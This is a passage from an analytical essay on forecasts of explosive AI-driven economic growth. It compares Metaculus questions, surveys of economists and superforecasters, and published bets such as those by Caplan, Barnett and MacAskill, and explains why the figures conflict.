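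Disagreement over dates can hide expectations of explosive growth even more. Suppose ten forecasters are each certain that growth will reach 30% in one year and be 3% in every other, but each names a different year. In any given year at least nine predict 3%, so the median is always 3%, although all ten expect explosive growth. Cunningham acknowledged that smooth forecasts could be consistent with dramatic effects if forecasters disagree or are unsure how fast AI will improve.

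The Metaculus question about average growth five years after AGI would give a sceptic better support, because it assumes AGI has arrived. Its latest median of 7.41% is higher than Moll and Imas's baseline but far below 30%, which suggests that many forecasters expect something to slow the economy's response to AI.

### Economists and AI insiders

Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) also collects published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. The lowest is 0.07 percentage points, from the economist Daron Acemoglu. The Penn Wharton Budget Model estimates 0.15 points, and the bank Goldman Sachs estimates 1.5. The highest are 18%, from a scenario by Korinek and the economist Donghyun Suh, and 30%, from GATE. Over ten years, an extra 0.07 points a year would make the economy 0.7% larger, while growth of 30% a year would make it almost 14 times as large.

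These people disagree less about economics than the spread suggests, because they assume very different technologies. Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect 20% of tasks and that automating 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks, would be profitable within ten years. Korinek and Suh's 18% is for a scenario in which AI can do everything within 20 years. Their figure and GATE's 30% are total growth rates, although Cunningham listed them as additions to normal growth. Cunningham also quotes Erdil, GATE's lead author, who does not personally expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

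By August 2026 Cunningham had sorted the forecasts into two camps, "AI Insiders" and "Economists and Institutionalists". The sceptical essay *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), also in *Asterisk*, suggests that the camps may differ more in their starting beliefs than in their beliefs about AI. Moll and Imas suspect that insiders extrapolate from their own surroundings, where AI has changed work far more than in most of the economy. They cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has said that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year, and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thought 30% or more was possible within a decade.

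However, prominent insiders may not be typical of their colleagues. In the survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median employee of an AI company expected US growth of 2.5% a year, the same as the median academic economist.

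## How much the forecasts can show

Both sides of the growth debate can find support on Metaculus, partly because its forecasts conflict. In October 2025, forecasts of when the world economy would first grow 30% in a year implied a 50% to 75% chance that this would happen before 2101. A month later, forecasts of the highest growth rate in any year this century implied a chance of only about 25%.

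The wording of the two questions makes the conflict worse. Only the first appears to exclude recoveries from a slump. If a year's output is 30% above the earlier peak, it is also at least 30% above the previous year's output. The second question should therefore have the higher probability, but its probability was at most half that of the first.

### Why the questions disagree

The same problem appears over a shorter period. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, bet Barnett in 2023 that world output would not exceed its earlier peak by 30% in any year before 2043. In December 2024, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* gave him an 84.4% chance of winning, leaving about 16% for explosive growth. The date forecasts from October 2025 imply a 25% to 50% chance of explosive growth by the same deadline, or about 34% if the probability rises evenly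 between the lower quartile and the median. The ten months between the two sets of forecasts probably don't explain the difference, since in autumn 2024 the median date was even earlier.

A more likely explanation is that different people answered. The question on Caplan's bet had 37 forecasters, the one on this century's highest growth had 51, and the date question had 114. The chance stood at 45% in July 2025 on *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*, a play-money market with the same threshold and deadline as Caplan's bet. Caplan's reputation may also have mattered. Metaculus's announcement of a series of questions about his bets mentioned his winning streak of nearly two decades. Forecasters with no strong view on growth could reasonably defer to that record, though nobody can tell how many did.

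With so few forecasters, a handful of people can move the figures a long way. In February 2025, when 46 people had answered the Metaculus question on this century's highest growth, the upper quartile was 76.1%. By November it had fallen to 30.1%, although there were only five more forecasters and the median had hardly changed. The February forecasters also gave a 5.8% chance of growth above 10,000%, which would make the world economy more than a hundred times larger in one year. When opinions differ this much, a few new or revised forecasts can determine whether the upper quartile is above or below 30%.

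Some forecasts are probably also out of date, because forecasters don't have to revisit a question after answering it. Barnett's question about growth after human-level AI has been open since 2020, and it gained only nine forecasters on Metaculus in the year to October 2025.

Two other forecasts moved in opposite directions over the same year. The chance of a four-year doubling of output before 2050 rose by nine percentage points, while the median date for 30% growth moved about four years later. Forecasters who had become more confident of fast growth by 2050 should have moved that date earlier. Changes of this size are therefore weak evidence that forecasters have learned anything new about growth.

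Barnett's question is easier to reconcile with the date question. Its 58% assumes that human-level AI arrives, whereas the date question makes no such assumption. If there is a 90% chance that it arrives in time, the overall chance of explosive growth is

0.9 × 0.58 ≈ 0.52

which matches the even odds that the date question implies. The 90% is only an illustration, and how reasonable it is depends on the deadline. For the full 15 years to fit in before 2055, human-level AI must arrive by 2040. A 90% chance of that looks high, since the Metaculus median for transformative AI, probably a stricter standard, was June 2037 at about that time. A 90% chance of arrival by 2085 is easier to believe, and the resulting 52% falls just inside the range that the date question implies for the whole century.

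By the same arithmetic, a 25% chance of 30% growth this century is consistent with the forecast on Barnett's question only if the chance of human-level AI by about 2085 is 43% or less. That is hard to reconcile with the forecasts for transformative AI, so the forecast of this century's highest growth seems to be the one that doesn't fit with the others.

Forecasts on Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021) were closer to Barnett's. In January 2025 the upper quartile was 14.75 years, which implies about a 75% chance that 25% growth would come before AGI or within 15 years after it. This is higher than 58%, as expected with a lower growth threshold and a longer period.

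### The reliability of long-range forecasts

Forecasts that agree can still be wrong, and people have little reason to work hard on distant questions. Metaculus plans to resolve Barnett's question by 2100 and the question about years from AGI to 25% growth by 2200, when none of today's forecasters is likely to be alive. In its project with Our World in Data, Metaculus offered $8,000 in prizes for accurate forecasts one year ahead and another $8,000 for those three years ahead. For forecasts of 2032, 2052 and 2122, it instead offered $4,000 in prizes for comments. The public questions attracted an average of 19 forecasters each. In its report on the project, Metaculus acknowledged that forecasts become less accurate as the horizon lengthens.

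Nobody will score the forecasts if civilisation ends first, so a forecaster who wants only the best score should ignore that possibility. Suppose someone sees a 10% chance that AI destroys civilisation before growth takes off, a 45% chance of explosive growth and a 45% chance of neither. Their honest forecast for explosive growth is 45%, but they would get the best expected score by forecasting 50%, the chance of explosive growth if AI doesn't destroy civilisation first. The distortion is small here, but it grows as the forecaster puts a higher probability on catastrophe.

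There is also little evidence that anyone is good at this kind of forecast. Barnett's question can test forecasters only if human-level AI arrives. Superforecasters earned their exceptional records in forecasting tournaments with much shorter-range questions.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 provides one of the few relevant tests. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts forecast dangers to humanity and tried to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Their records therefore give no clear reason to trust one group over the other on growth by 2100, where their forecasts differed by a factor of seven.

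Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given probabilities of 7% to 20% to the scores that language models later achieved on three benchmarks, and experts had given 21% to 44%.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) found the same pattern in the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. AI researchers badly underestimated progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem as hard as the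 Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

These errors are a good reason to expect advanced AI sooner than superforecasters do, but they don't show how it will affect growth. Todd noted that most forecasters had correctly expected no large effect on GDP by now. That is also weak evidence, because most people who predict explosive growth did not expect it by 2026. In the calculation above, faster AI progress can raise the 90% to 100% at most, which would raise the chance of explosive growth only from 52% to 58%. The remaining uncertainty is about how the economy would respond to human-level AI, which no benchmark measures.

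### Surveys of economists and forecasters

Ezra Karger and colleagues tried to separate these two sources of disagreement in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. They analysed answers from 69 economists, 27 people in the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Answering took eight hours on average. Experts earned $100 an hour, with extra prizes for the best written reasoning but apparently none for accuracy.

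The median forecast for US growth from 2025 to 2029 was about 2.5% a year in every group. The researchers also asked for forecasts under a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. Under this scenario, the median forecasts for growth in 2045–2049 were 3.5% a year among economists, 4.0% among superforecasters, 4.5% among the public and 5.3% among the AI industry and policy experts combined.

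Economists disagreed much more about growth under a given scenario than about which scenario was likely. For 2030, disagreement about growth within scenarios accounted for 16.1% of the variance in their combined growth forecasts, and disagreement about the scenarios' likelihood accounted for 0.3%. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. Some of the 16.1% may reflect different interpretations of the "rapid" scenario, since it covered robots as well as software. Even so, these figures suggest that better evidence about AI progress would not bring economists' growth forecasts much closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises the economists' written reasons, which included slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, and an ageing population.

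Karger and colleagues concluded that no group forecasts anything like 30% growth, which is true of the medians. But the survey was not a good test of the chance of one exceptional year. It asked about five-year averages, and one year of 30% growth with four of 2.5% averages only 7.5% a year. The median economist gave a 10% chance that average growth would exceed 7.0% in 2045–2049 under the rapid scenario, so most of them considered such a period very unlikely but possible. The researchers also capped the combined distributions at 10%, although some experts had forecast growth well above that. They suspected that respondents had relied too heavily on the historical growth rates shown in the survey.

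The closest Metaculus equivalent is the question about average world growth five years after AGI, which had a median forecast of 6.01% in June 2026. That is not far above the AI experts' forecast of 5.3% for the United States, which normally grows more slowly than the world. Much of the apparent gap between Metaculus and the survey may therefore come from comparing forecasts of a single record year with forecasts of an average.

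The 2022 tournament had a question much closer to the Metaculus ones, about whether world GDP would exceed its earlier peak by 15% in any year by 2100. The median probability was 2.75% among superforecasters and 19% among experts, according to an account by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute. The Metaculus date forecasts imply a better-than-even chance of growth twice that fast. However, the tournament forecasts are old, since they closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

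After the tournament, participants answered a survey that included the same question and another on the chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined as the same 15% rise in world GDP.

| Group | Respondents | 15% growth by 2070, under the name "transformative AI" | 15% growth by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 78 | 3.8% | 3% |
| All experts | 58 | 16% | 10% |
| Domain experts | 23 | 15% | 5% |

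Growth that arrives by 2070 has also arrived by 2100, so the probabilities in the right-hand column should be at least as high as those in the left. They are lower in every group, and only a third as high among domain experts. The groups were the same size for both questions, so different respondents probably don't explain the difference. People seem to have given a higher probability when the question mentioned AI. So the Metaculus forecasts might conflict even if the same people had answered every question.

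### Bets on fast growth

Barnett made two bets on explosive growth by 1 January 2043. *Explosive Growth Bet*, a blog post by Caplan, gives the terms of both. Barnett wins the bet with Ted Sanders if either real GWP or world primary energy consumption exceeds its earlier yearly peak by 30%. Sanders would then pay what $4,000 of S&P 500 index fund shares bought in July 2023 is worth by then. Otherwise, Barnett pays the value of $1,000 of the same shares. The bet with Caplan covers only GWP, with stakes of $2,000 and $500. Caplan expects political obstacles such as building permits to hold growth down, however good the technology is.

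At odds of four to one, a bettor on fast growth who believes its probability is p expects to win 4p for each dollar staked and to lose 1 − p. The two are equal when

4p = 1 − p, so p = 20%

Someone who cares only about the expected payoff should back fast growth if p is above 20% and bet against it if p is below. The odds do not show how far either person's p is from 20%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) reached the figure in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* by multiplying the probabilities of many steps they considered necessary. If Sanders gives Barnett's conditions a 1% chance, he expects to gain about $950, not counting any rise in share prices, and should have accepted much worse odds.

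The break-even point also assumes that a dollar is worth as much in a boom as in normal times. If everyone is much richer, winning a few thousand dollars matters less. Let v be the value of a dollar after explosive growth, relative to its value without it. The break-even probability becomes

p = 1 / (1 + 4v)

If v is one half, the break-even probability rises to 33%, and if v is one quarter, it rises to 50%. A person who thinks explosive growth has a 30% chance could then sensibly bet against it. Caplan set the stakes in shares because $2,000 in cash would be trivial in 2043 if Barnett turned out to be right. If share prices rise as fast as incomes, the larger payout roughly offsets the lower value of each dollar. The terms do not cover the case where the winner cannot collect because the same AI has caused a catastrophe.

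Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a later bet that is less informative about growth. Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wins $5,000 if real GWP in any year by the end of 2044 is plausibly at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky breaks even if his chance of winning is about 17%, but that chance covers both a boom and a collapse. Output could also quadruple in 20 years with growth of just 7.2% a year.

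The largest of these bets has the earliest deadline. In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 on fast US growth against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho, again at odds of four to one. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, MacAskill's side wins if real US GDP per person in any quarter through 2033 is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Moll thinks even 10% growth is extremely unlikely over that period, so he presumably puts the chance of 15% growth far below the 20% implied by the odds.

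The stakes rise with consumer prices, so inflation doesn't reduce what the winnings can buy, but a winner who has become richer will still value them less. This should distort the break-even probability only slightly, because the bet settles as soon as official figures show that growth has passed the threshold. If incomes are 15% higher by then and the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion, the break-even probability is about 22%. It would be about 71% if the bet paid out after incomes had risen tenfold.
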